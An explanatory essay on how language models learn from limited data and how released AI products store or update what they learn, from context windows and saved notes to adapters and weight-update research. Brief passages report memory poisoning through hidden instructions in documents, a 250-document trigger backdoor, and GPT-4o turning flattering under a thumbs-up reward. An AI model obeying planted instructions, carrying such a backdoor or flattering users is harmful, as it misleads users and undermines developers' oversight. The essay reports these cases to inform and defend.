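This ratio compares tokens with words, which *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) warns BabyLM entrants not to treat as interchangeable. At a typical 1.3 tokens per English word, the ratio falls to about 280,000, and even that is rough because Qwen3's data covers 119 languages and dialects as well as code. Repetition affects the ratio more. The rules in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) let an entrant show a model up to a billion words in total, which usually means ten passes through the same text, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Qwen3 was trained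 on about 28,000 times that billion-word total.

Models trained on about as much language as a child receives are usually tested with BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right when it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and a majority vote among them reaches 96%.

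Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child has to move the second "is". Moving the first gives "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on up to 50 million words barely beat chance at picking the right version. The kind of text they train on also makes little difference. Two models trained on 4.3 million words each, one on transcripts of conversations with children and the other on Wikipedia, got the same BLiMP score. If models learned as children do, the kind of input would probably matter more.

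Results in the challenge have not improved quickly either. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, a version of the previous year's winner. On language tasks, the top entry averaged 58.4 and the baseline 63.0. The organisers also tried giving models things that children have, such as pictures to go with the words and a teacher to correct them. Entries with a teacher did no better than the text-only ones, and none with pictures beat its baselines, though the way the organisers supplied the images may have held models back.

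Leaderboard figures from before the 2026 workshop look similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in early May was 80.75%, from a model in the 100-million-word track. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) claims the top score in the same track, 59.54%, on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing earns 50%.

Reviewers interpret these results differently. The BabyLM organisers conclude in Wilcox et al. (2025) that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from human-scale data, though not yet by psychologically plausible mechanisms. Bazin and colleagues conclude that models still need more text than a person encounters to score consistently high. Both conclusions can fit the same results, because the first is roughly right for common grammar and the second for constructions that children rarely hear.

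The large models also complicate the 360,000 figure. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words, and some entries in the third round matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The extra trillions of words evidently improve a model's grammar rather little, but they do add knowledge, reasoning and, in particular, in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the entries by prompting but couldn't, because robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning, the quick learning that looks most human in today's models, therefore depends on far more text than any child hears.

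In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn, on and off, between the ages of six and 25 months, together with transcripts of what people said. The model matched a word to the correct one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did only modestly better than chance on new, isolated pictures of objects. This is good evidence that a general-purpose learner can connect some everyday nouns to what they name using a small part of one child's experience. It is little evidence about verbs or grammar, and the model was given transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from sound.

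### Objections to the comparison

Defenders of current models reply that evolution served as pretraining for humans. Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point, since frontier models take up terabytes. Still, a very long search can produce a short program, so the genome could encode a good learning procedure, along with drives such as hunger and curiosity that steer it. Evolution probably explains part of the human advantage, but engineers would still have to discover what it produced.

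Word counts also leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that including the senses brings a person to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would shrink the gap with Qwen3 to a factor of between a few hundred and a few thousand. The LessWrong essay estimates that the sensory stream matches or exceeds a frontier model's whole corpus. These estimates are so far apart mostly because they include different amounts of a very repetitive signal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects in the comments that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent. That seems decisive to me, because it means general intelligence doesn't depend on most of the sensory data.

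Could sheer size close the gap? The brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, against roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model by Patel's estimate, and bigger models do learn more from each token. He tests the idea with the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

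The published fit has α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is β/α, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times larger for the same loss. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which is close to Patel's "factor of ~10". The formula describes current training methods, so it can't rule out a better one, but it suggests that increasing size alone won't reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands.

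The breadth of what models learn is a better defence of their inefficiency. No person reads 119 languages or knows most of medicine and law, so the ratio of a model's total training data to a person's doesn't compare equal achievements. A fairer comparison is how much teaching an educated person and a pretrained model each need to learn one more skill. Patel points out that a trained programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts. He also concedes that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This makes inefficient learning affordable for common tasks, but it doesn't help where data is scarce.

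### Where the best-known figures come from

Patel's one-millionth figure assumes that a person encounters 2,000 words an hour, sixteen hours a day, for eighteen years. That makes about 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He compares this with "10s to 100s of trillions" for frontier models. Ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000, and 200 trillion would give a million. "Close to a million fold" is therefore the top of a wide range, and it compares how much text each learner has encountered. In his later essay, he says that models are "1/1-millionth as sample efficient as humans during training". That claim would require both to have reached the same level of skill. Anyone quoting it should at least keep the words "during training", since Patel thinks that efficiency within a session has been improving.

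The claim that people learn StarCraft II over 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar comes from dividing 60,000 years of self-play by 23 years of human practice. The 23 years is a deliberate overestimate, which assumes that a professional plays sixteen hours a day from birth to 35. For a player who practised eight hours a day for five years, the total would be under two years and the ratio about 36,000. But the LessWrong essay puts AlphaStar's self-play at 13,300 years, which lowers the original ratio to about 570. The self-play figures may differ because AlphaStar trained as a league of many agents, and a total can cover one agent or all of them. "Faster" is also misleading, because the agents played in parallel and finished in weeks.

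AlphaStar is also an old system. The newer EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and plans inside it. After about two hours of play on each of a set of Atari games, it scored above the human baseline on average, though it still struggled where rewards were rare. Byrnes objects that a comparison with people should count practice inside a learned model as practice.

Comparisons of driving practice need the same care. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a teenager with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, those miles take about 6.7 million hours, or over 130,000 times the teenager's practice. Counting the teenager's whole waking life up to sixteen cuts the ratio to about 70. Adding Waymo's billions of simulated miles would raise it,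 but many of the real miles came after the cars could already drive, so counting them overstates the practice the cars needed. Byrnes makes a better argument than these ratios do when he says that no existing algorithm could spend eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours.

An announcement that claims human-like efficiency should therefore state the level of skill reached, what the system knew beforehand, and whether simulated practice counts. The other properties need separate evidence:

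| Property | Human evidence | Model in training | Model within a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Strong with relevant background, much weaker without it | Weak: often hundreds or thousands of attempts per task | Often strong, sometimes from one example |
| Retention over years | Heavy early loss, then decades of stability for some material | Lasts in fixed weights, but further training can damage it | Ends with the session unless outside software saves it |
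| Transfer to new tasks | Patchy: people often miss a useful analogy without a hint | Disputed, especially from short tasks to long ones | Good for new notations and conventions, less clear for distant analogies |
| Choosing what to learn | Present in infancy | Developers choose the data and tasks, though some game agents seek novelty | Can look things up, within a task someone else set |
| Delayed or ambiguous feedback | Possible but unreliable | Weak where nobody can rerun the task | Only if the feedback arrives before the session ends |
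| Learning while acting | Continuous | During reinforcement learning, until release | Yes, but only through the context window |

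## Finding where a released system stores what it learns

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant on Monday that her company writes dates as "7 October", and on Friday the assistant gets the format right in a different task. Its developer may well call this learning. The correction could have lasted because the conversation was still open, because the software had summarised it or saved a note, or because the developer had changed some of the model's weights. These methods differ in what they keep, who benefits, what resources they use and how they fail, and an outsider can often tell them apart.

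### The context window

In every chat product, a user's correction stays in the context window word for word while the conversation is open, along with everything else the user typed. Only that conversation benefits from the correction. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that someone who writes a paper with a language model has to put the paper back into the context before starting on a follow-up.

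The main cost is computer memory. For each token, a transformer stores two vectors in every layer: a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which holds what they take from it. Consider a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of these vectors) in each layer, 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number, which are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B:

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 vectors × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

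A million tokens therefore need about 330 GB. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel imagines fitting six months of work into a context window, which is about 1,000 hours at full time. If a job involves 10,000 tokens an hour, a little below the pace of continuous speech, those hours come to 10 million tokens and need about 3.3 TB. That is over twenty times the memory that the model's weights take up, and it would fill 41 chips with 80 GB each for one user.

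Newer designs need much less memory. DeepSeek's V3 model stores a single compressed vector of 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, which takes 0.07 MB per token, or 0.7 TB for the same 1,000 hours. Kimi Linear, a design from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces three out of every four attention layers with layers whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. Applying that ratio to V3's figure would leave about 0.18 TB, nearly nineteen times less than the original 3.3 TB. Storing each number in one byte would halve that.

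A network with only fixed-size layers would need no more memory for a longer job, but it would have to compress six months of work into the same space as an afternoon's. Zhoubian and colleagues list lost detail and interference between stored items as the main risks of this kind of memory. In a context window, accuracy tends to fall as the window fills, even when all the text fits.

### Compaction

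When a conversation gets close to the limit, some products replace the earlier part with a summary. This is called compaction, and Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code does it automatically. It needs only one extra piece of writing from the model, and it lets the current user keep working. But the model no longer has access to anything the summary omits. The summary will probably keep a date format, which is short and looks like a rule, but it is much more likely to lose the reason the team abandoned a software library on Tuesday.

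Repeated compaction makes this worse. At a ratio of six to one, a 60,000-token conversation becomes a 10,000-token summary. Suppose the user then adds 60,000 tokens of new work and the software compacts everything again. If it shortened all the text evenly, about 1,700 tokens of the original conversation would remain, and a third round would leave about 280. A good summary gives more space to what the user will need later. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, to work across several context windows through compaction, so current products may do better than a simple instruction to summarise.

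### Saved notes, retrieval and "fake" continual learning

Most products carry the date format into a new conversation by saving it outside the model. The model writes a short note, and the software stores it in a file or database, often with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user returns on Friday, the software finds the notes whose numbers are closest to those of her new request and adds them to the context window before the model answers. The notes last until someone deletes them, and they usually benefit one user or team. Storing them costs little, but each one takes up context when the software retrieves it.

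Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT keeps details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code has an "auto memory" for notes on preferences and feedback. The Digital Trends article *Your AI Saves Your Details. It Still Doesn't Remember You* describes the support pages of two leading assistants. One company calls its memory a continually updated synthesis and compares the previous version to a separate notepad. The other's product searches old conversations and builds a memory that the user can view, edit, export or switch off. These are all features of the software around the model, and nothing in the descriptions suggests that the model's weights change.

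Instructions can also be saved as "skills". A skill is a text prompt that explains how to do a task, such as editing a PDF, and the agent reads it before starting. Rocket Drew of The Information reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent software OpenClaw all use them. OpenClaw users can get skills from a public site, so one person's instructions can help many others without retraining the model, but those users have to trust whoever wrote the instructions.

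Saved notes can mislead even when each one is accurate. In Digital Trends' example, an assistant recalls that Julie approved a budget but not that she changed roles three weeks ago. A search based on similar meaning can also miss a relevant note. If a user requests a press release without mentioning dates, the search may not find the note about the company's date format. Attackers can also add false notes. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document or web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which then affected later conversations.

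Better training might help models use their notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, proposes rewarding a model for notes that improve its work on similar tasks, and testing it on dissimilar tasks so that it learns when to ignore its notes. A penalty for length would stop the notes from filling the context window. The proposal is untested, and its author expects some risk that the notes would become too dense for people to read.

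A report in The Information, "Don't Get Tricked By Fake 'Continual Learning'", complains that companies pass off such notes as continual learning. The blog post *The Reality of 'Continual Learning'* summarises the report as finding that many start-ups advertise continual learning but mostly store user preferences and retrieve them later. The outlet's reporter Stephanie Palazzolo also discussed the trend on its show of 18 February 2026, *Anthropic’s $6.4B+ Revenue Share, Meta & Nvidia’s Partnership*. *Podcast Digest* (2026), an unofficial summary of the show, adds that start-ups make the same pitch to investors, and it compares the usual workaround to a "cheat sheet".

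Neither summary gives the number of start-ups involved. The report is a good reason to ask where a product stores what it learns, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how likely a given company is to be exaggerating. Usage also varies within The Information, where Drew describes skills as a workaround that gets AI "to continually learn". Good notes can count as continual learning under Hou and colleagues' wider definition, but a company misleads people if it says that the model itself improves when only the notes do.

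A product's name can suggest that it learns without showing where any learning is stored. Supermemory, which sells memory software for AI applications, has a product called Learner-1. A buyer would still need to ask whether any weights change, whose weights they are, and what remains after the stored text is deleted.

### Extra weights for one customer

A developer can put the date format into weights without altering the main model. The usual method is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, LoRA uses

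W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where B and A are two thin grids, r is their narrow dimension and α is a scaling number. A grid of 3,584 by 3,584 holds 12.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together hold about 115,000, or 0.9% as many. Training changes only B and A, and removing them restores the original model exactly.

The adapter makes a lasting change to the model's behaviour, which benefits the customer who owns it in every session. The customer pays for training and then for loading the adapter. An adapter may learn the examples too narrowly, and it normally fits only the base model it was trained with, so the customer must train it again when a new base model is released. Google sells this kind of tuning for its Gemini models. Engram, a start-up, says it trains a separate model for each team. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders say they want the model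 to understand a company as a long-serving employee does, but this is a goal rather than a test result.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared an adapter with repeated compaction in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*. They propose that an assistant keep the day's conversations in its context and then move what it learned into an adapter overnight, much as the brain is thought to do during sleep. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten conversations between a software developer and an assistant, each of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens, about projects such as a data pipeline and a game. It also wrote 1,146 questions about the conversations. Most were about facts of the project, and the rest were about the developer's preferences and corrections to the assistant's mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, had to answer them.

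For the compaction test, the researchers summarised each conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project, and repeated both steps twice. They then asked questions about the original conversation. For the consolidation test, Claude extracted facts from the original conversation and all three continuations, and wrote 20 short practice exchanges for each fact. The researchers trained an adapter on these exchanges, roughly 18,000 per project, and asked the same questions with no conversation in the context window.

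| What the model had | Preferences | Corrections | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Summary and new work, after three compactions | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Most of the loss came from the first compaction, and the model then answered 43.2% correctly. The adapter did better in all ten projects. This is good evidence that a small adapter can hold hundreds of facts about a project, including details that summaries tend to drop.

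The experiment is much weaker evidence about current products. The original conversation and its continuations total about 240,000 tokens, which would fit in a million-token window without compaction. The six-to-one compaction ratio comes from a blog post about Claude Code, and the researchers simulated the compaction. They also gave the compacted model no saved notes to search, although Claude Code can keep them. Consolidation also had two small advantages in its test. The practice exchanges had the same short format as the test, and the researchers chose the number of training passes that scored best on the test questions.

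More importantly for claims about continual learning, Dennis and colleagues trained a new adapter on the whole history at each update. Scores stayed between 80% and 82% as the history grew, but no adapter had to learn new material while retaining what it had already learned. The old conversations, or the facts extracted from them, must be kept for the next round of training, which takes longer as they accumulate. The researchers also didn't measure general knowledge, coding ability or safety behaviour after the update, so they can't say what the model lost.

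Training took about 1.5 hours per project on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, or 8.2 hours on a high-end consumer graphics card. The researchers estimated the full cost with a rented chip at around $5 per user per night. That would be about $1,800 a year, compared with $240 for a typical $20-a-month subscription. A company might reasonably pay this for an engineer's AI assistant, but it is far too much for most chatbot users.

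### Retraining on user data and updates during use

The developer could also train the date format into the next version of the model. Everyone who uses that version would get the format, including companies that write "October 7". Retraining therefore suits lessons that apply widely, such as how to avoid a common coding mistake, better than one customer's preferences. It also takes another round of data collection, training and testing.

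Trajectory, a start-up, offers retraining from user interactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it was training its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accepted or rejected the suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next one took an hour and a half to two hours, according to the company. It reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Each version is still a snapshot with fixed weights, but the gap between versions is short enough for the product to improve within a day. Acceptance is easy to record and arrives within seconds, but most work doesn't produce feedback that is so quick and easy to collect.

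A model can learn the wrong behavior from user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. It could restore the earlier version quickly because it still had the previous weights.

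OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep memory separate from training. ChatGPT has separate settings for memory and for whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Since 2025 Anthropic has asked users of its consumer products whether it may train future models on their chats, and its policy is not to change the weights behind an existing model ID. Google's privacy information for Gemini also covers the use of chats to improve its services. Agreeing to these uses of chats may improve a later model, but not the current one.

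Companies sometimes describe their training in ways that blur the difference between updating a released model and training its successor. In October 2025 Peter Hoeschele, who ran OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said that the company's models were essentially in constant training mode, according to The Information's newsletter *AI Agenda*. The most natural reading of his remark is that OpenAI keeps training the next version while customers use a fixed copy of the current one.

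Models whose weights change during use are still mostly found in research, and no general assistant from these three companies is known to work this way. Such a system could save its changes for one user, share them with everyone or discard them after the task. Some forms of test-time training, which adjusts weights while the model works on a problem, discard the changes, so nothing carries over to the next task. The extra training also uses computing power during the conversation. Zhoubian and colleagues warn that the weights may drift or become unstable, or that the model may improve at the wrong objective.

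Palazzolo reported in *What If LLMs Could Continue Learning?* that researchers at Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, had asked whether language models could go on learning after training. According to *Podcast Digest*, the company built a model in late 2024 that could update its weights, but the model couldn't distinguish new knowledge from invented information. For example, an employee who kept claiming to be the chief executive might eventually get access to salary records. *The Reality of 'Continual Learning'* explains that Writer responded by keeping a record of who may update the model. This is feasible inside a company with a staff directory but much harder with hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

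### Why developers freeze the weights

The economic reason is that one copy of a model can serve many people at once. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and a model the size of Llama 3 70B has about 140 GB of weights. If a hundred users share a copy, the chips can read the weights once and produce a token for each user. A hundred personal copies would take up 14 TB, and the chips would have to read each one separately. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory and reading because users still share the large base model. The adapter in the consolidation experiment has about 10 million weights, or 20 MB.

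Freezing also keeps safety tests relevant. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* quotes Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at the company, on what customers expect: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that learned separately from each user could behave differently for each of them. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes letting such systems learn in a sandbox before release to see how their behaviour develops, then forecasting further changes after release. Saved notes raise the same concern to some extent, because they can alter a system's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, but people can read and delete them.

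Poisoning is harder to prevent when a system learns from whatever users type. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number stayed about the same for models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. The experiment tested pretraining and a fairly harmless behavior, so it doesn't establish how easily someone could poison a system through chat. But a popular product receives 250 messages almost instantly, and a developer that updated the weights continuously would have little time to inspect them.

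Shared weights can also leak private information. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. If a model trained on one customer's conversations and then served another, a similar attack might recover the first customer's confidential material. A separate adapter for each customer reduces this risk considerably, as long as the company never loads the wrong one.

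Finally, a weight update is hard to undo selectively. Someone who saved the wrong date format as a note can delete that line, but gradient descent spreads the same lesson across many weights that also hold other knowledge, and no list records which message caused which change. The developer can restore an earlier snapshot, but that also removes everything useful the model has since learned. Training a fresh adapter without the unwanted example is cleaner, as long as the developer has kept the rest of the data.

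### Checks an outsider can run

Someone with access to two accounts can learn a lot about a product in an afternoon, though the effects of overnight or monthly training take longer to appear. The tester should make up about twenty facts and rules, such as a supplier code and an unusual filing procedure, and teach them to the system on one account only. The material should be invented because a model can often guess what people want. In the consolidation experiment, Qwen got nearly a third of the preference questions right with no information. Asking the second account the same questions shows how often the system guesses correctly. The tester should also record the model version each time, since a new release could explain a change.

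1. Start a new session on the first account with the memory features on, and ask about the invented facts. If the system recalls them, something has survived beyond the context window.
2. Clear the memory store. This means deleting saved notes, uploaded files, project instructions and old conversations, then waiting for as long as the company says deletion takes. Ask again in another new session.
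3. Try a related task without mentioning the lesson. After teaching the date format, for example, ask for an event invitation. This tests whether the system applies what it stored as well as repeating it.
4. Retest old skills with a set of ordinary tasks that the system completed before the teaching began.

| Where the invented facts turn up | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only in the original conversation | Context window or compaction |
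| In new sessions, until the tester clears the store | Saved notes or retrieval |
| In new sessions on the first account, even after clearing | An adapter, or stored text that the user can't see |
| On both accounts, with the same model version | Shared notes, or shared weights that changed without a new version name |
| On both accounts, only after a new release | Retraining on user data |

To distinguish the context window from compaction, the tester can continue the original conversation until the software summarises it, then ask for a minor detail from the beginning. An adapter is harder to tell apart from hidden notes. The number of input tokens on a developer's bill sometimes helps, because retrieved notes add to it and weights don't. However, some companies may not charge for text they insert themselves. The tester may have to ask the company what it deletes and whether it will put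 the answer in a contract.

Retesting old skills takes more questions than people tend to expect. On 200 questions with a score of about 80%, chance alone gives each result a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the tester uses different questions before and after, a drop of less than about 8 points could easily be noise. The test is more sensitive if the tester uses the same questions both times and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It also helps to run the questions on a fixed snapshot of the same model, if the company offers one. If the snapshot's score drops by the same amount, the cause is probably the surrounding software or the grading, not anything the product learned.

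## Methods that change a model's weights after release

Researchers have many methods for updating a trained model's weights to add new knowledge or skills, and most work to some extent on small models. Each method has to prevent new learning from damaging old learning, keep the network able to learn, and select which experiences are worth an update.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It can happen in a model with only two weights. Suppose the model's output is a × x + b × y, where x and y are the inputs and a and b are the weights. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 2. Training has set both weights to 1, which gives 2. In task B, x is 1, y is 0 and the right output is −1. The model gives 1, which is too high by 2.

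If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so it is 2 for a and 0 for b. With a step size of 0.5, one step of gradient descent on task B gives

a = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0
b = 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1

The output for task B improves from 1 to 0, but the output for task A falls from 2 to 1. After more steps, a approaches −1, which gives the right output for task B but 0 instead of 2 for task A. Setting a = −1 and b = 3 would get both tasks right, but the examples from task B provided no signal to change b, and the loss no longer included task A. Large models share their weights among far more tasks, so training on one task can worsen performance on many others.

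Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats from houses or stop signs from school buses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

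Forgetting can't explain this result, because each test covered only the pair the network had just studied. In another experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of image, five new kinds at a time, while it continued to practise the old ones. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had never changed. Most of its network's units had become dormant. An assistant with both problems would forget what it learned earlier and also struggle to learn new things.

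Choosing what a model should learn is difficult because a user's correction may be wrong or may apply to only one document. Khurram Javed of Oak Lab also says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that updating a whole model on a single example harms what it already knew. Companies such as Cursor avoid this by pooling examples from many users, but then no user can teach the model something specific to their own work.

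Some updates improve a model very little. Liu and colleagues taught models eight Python libraries one at a time. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points where the model had started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on a library where it had started at 31.1%. Training loss fell normally on that library too, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the model had learned it.

### Replay and penalties on important weights

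The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training. In the two-weight model, the first step on task B gives a = 0 and b = 1. A step on the old example from task A then gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. If training keeps alternating, a approaches −1, b approaches 3, and the model gets both tasks right. The developer has to keep some of the old data, which takes up storage and may conflict with a promise to delete it.

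Another remedy does without the old data and makes important weights harder to move. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017 and tried it on handwritten digits and a series of Atari games. Its loss is

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × the sum of F × (new weight − old weight)² over all the weights

Here F estimates how much the old task depends on a weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the two-weight model, F is 1 for both weights. With λ = 1, a settles at 0 and b stays at 1, which leaves both tasks wrong by 1. This compromise misses the solution that replay finds. A large network has many weights that matter little to the old task, so the compromise is often better. But according to *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), estimating F reliably for a large language model takes a lot of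 computation and depends on implementation details.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of replay unusually fully. Their method, in-cell learning, starts from a model whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits, which allows 16 values. The method changes each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value, so rounding the updated weights reproduces the released file exactly. They taught a model several tasks in a row and found that, without replay, its score on the first task fell to 19.3% of the original after five later updates, compared with 84.8% with replay.

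In the two six-task runs on a model with 8 billion weights, replay largely solved the forgetting of taught tasks. Every earlier task finished at 92.8% or more of its score when newly taught. But the model lost much of its plasticity, or ability to learn new tasks. The score on a newly taught task fell from 0.761 to 0.376 over one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 over the other. The updates also reduced the model's general ability. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell 13.7 points over a full cycle.

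### Keeping a network able to learn

Continual backpropagation is Dohare and colleagues' remedy for lost plasticity. It adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary gradient descent:

1. During training, the software keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the next layer.
2. It regularly picks a tiny fraction of the least useful units, leaving out new ones that haven't had time to prove themselves.
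3. It gives those units fresh random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's answers barely change at first.
4. Gradient descent then puts the new units to use if they help.

This method performed best on the image pairs and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment. A much simpler technique, a penalty that keeps all the weights small, also let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 image pairs. Several earlier groups had observed plasticity loss, so the evidence for the problem doesn't come from only one laboratory.

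The experiments used small image networks and a simulated robot. Dohare and colleagues estimate that a systematic study takes one thousand to ten thousand times as much computing as training one network, which made studying large language models infeasible. The experiments also addressed a different problem from forgetting and weren't designed to measure it, so they don't support a company's claim that continual backpropagation cures forgetting.

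### Fast and slow weights

In Google's Titans design, the small memory module that updates during use learns to return a stored value when it receives a matching key, much as a dictionary returns a definition. When its answer is badly wrong, the slope of its loss is steep, and the design treats this as a sign of surprise. Each of the module's weights then changes roughly like this:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + η × previous change − θ × slope

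The slope term stores surprising material, the previous change carries some attention over to what follows, and α lets old material fade. Google published tests on models of up to 760 million weights, including searches for details in texts of more than two million tokens. Those tests are more like using a very large context window than learning over months in a job. A buyer should ask whether the company saves the module's weights when a session ends.

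*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to layers that update at several speeds. It describes an ordinary transformer as having only the two extremes. The attention mechanism responds to every token, while the layers that hold most of the model's knowledge never change after training. The paper's model, HOPE, adds speeds in between. For example, three blocks of layers might update every 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it learned, while the slow block keeps a compressed version for longer and can help restore what the fast one has lost.

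HOPE has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. Ali Behrouz and colleagues tested it on learning new languages, adding new categories and answering questions about new documents, among other tasks, and it beat standard transformers on a number of benchmarks. The site Transformer points out that the tests did not check whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Bing Liu told the site that the method was "not a breakthrough" and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He also objected that people still have to prepare neat packages of data for it. Behrouz, too, doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

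The later paper *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Liu's criticism. According to the paper, HOPE postpones forgetting but has to fit new knowledge into the same capacity. Forgetting can still be catastrophic when the layers' different schedules coincide.

Rich Sutton is far more optimistic. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. That algorithm would need to give every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. It would also need to keep adding random units to the network and retain the useful ones.

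The two-weight model shows how this could work. Suppose the network adds a unit that computes x − y, which is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, with an outgoing weight c. If a and b have tiny step sizes and c has a larger one, training on task B moves c to about −2. The output for task B becomes 1 − 2 = −1, while the output for task A stays at 2. It is hard to design an algorithm that finds a suitable unit and the right step sizes by itself, among billions of weights and without knowing which task comes next.

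Sutton hopes to combine the two ingredients "in the next couple years", so he is forecasting the results of an algorithm he is still developing, at a company that depends on it. Javed adds that nobody could simply apply the method to an existing model, because the model has to learn its step sizes during training from scratch. Liu was judging a published method, Nested Learning, and could be right about it even if Sutton turns out to be right about forgetting.

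### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material, since a passage of text may not be good training material as it stands. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications, which can also include training settings. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, then asks the copy questions without showing it the passage. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that led to good answers. Zweiger compares the resulting self-edits to a good study sheet, according to MIT News.

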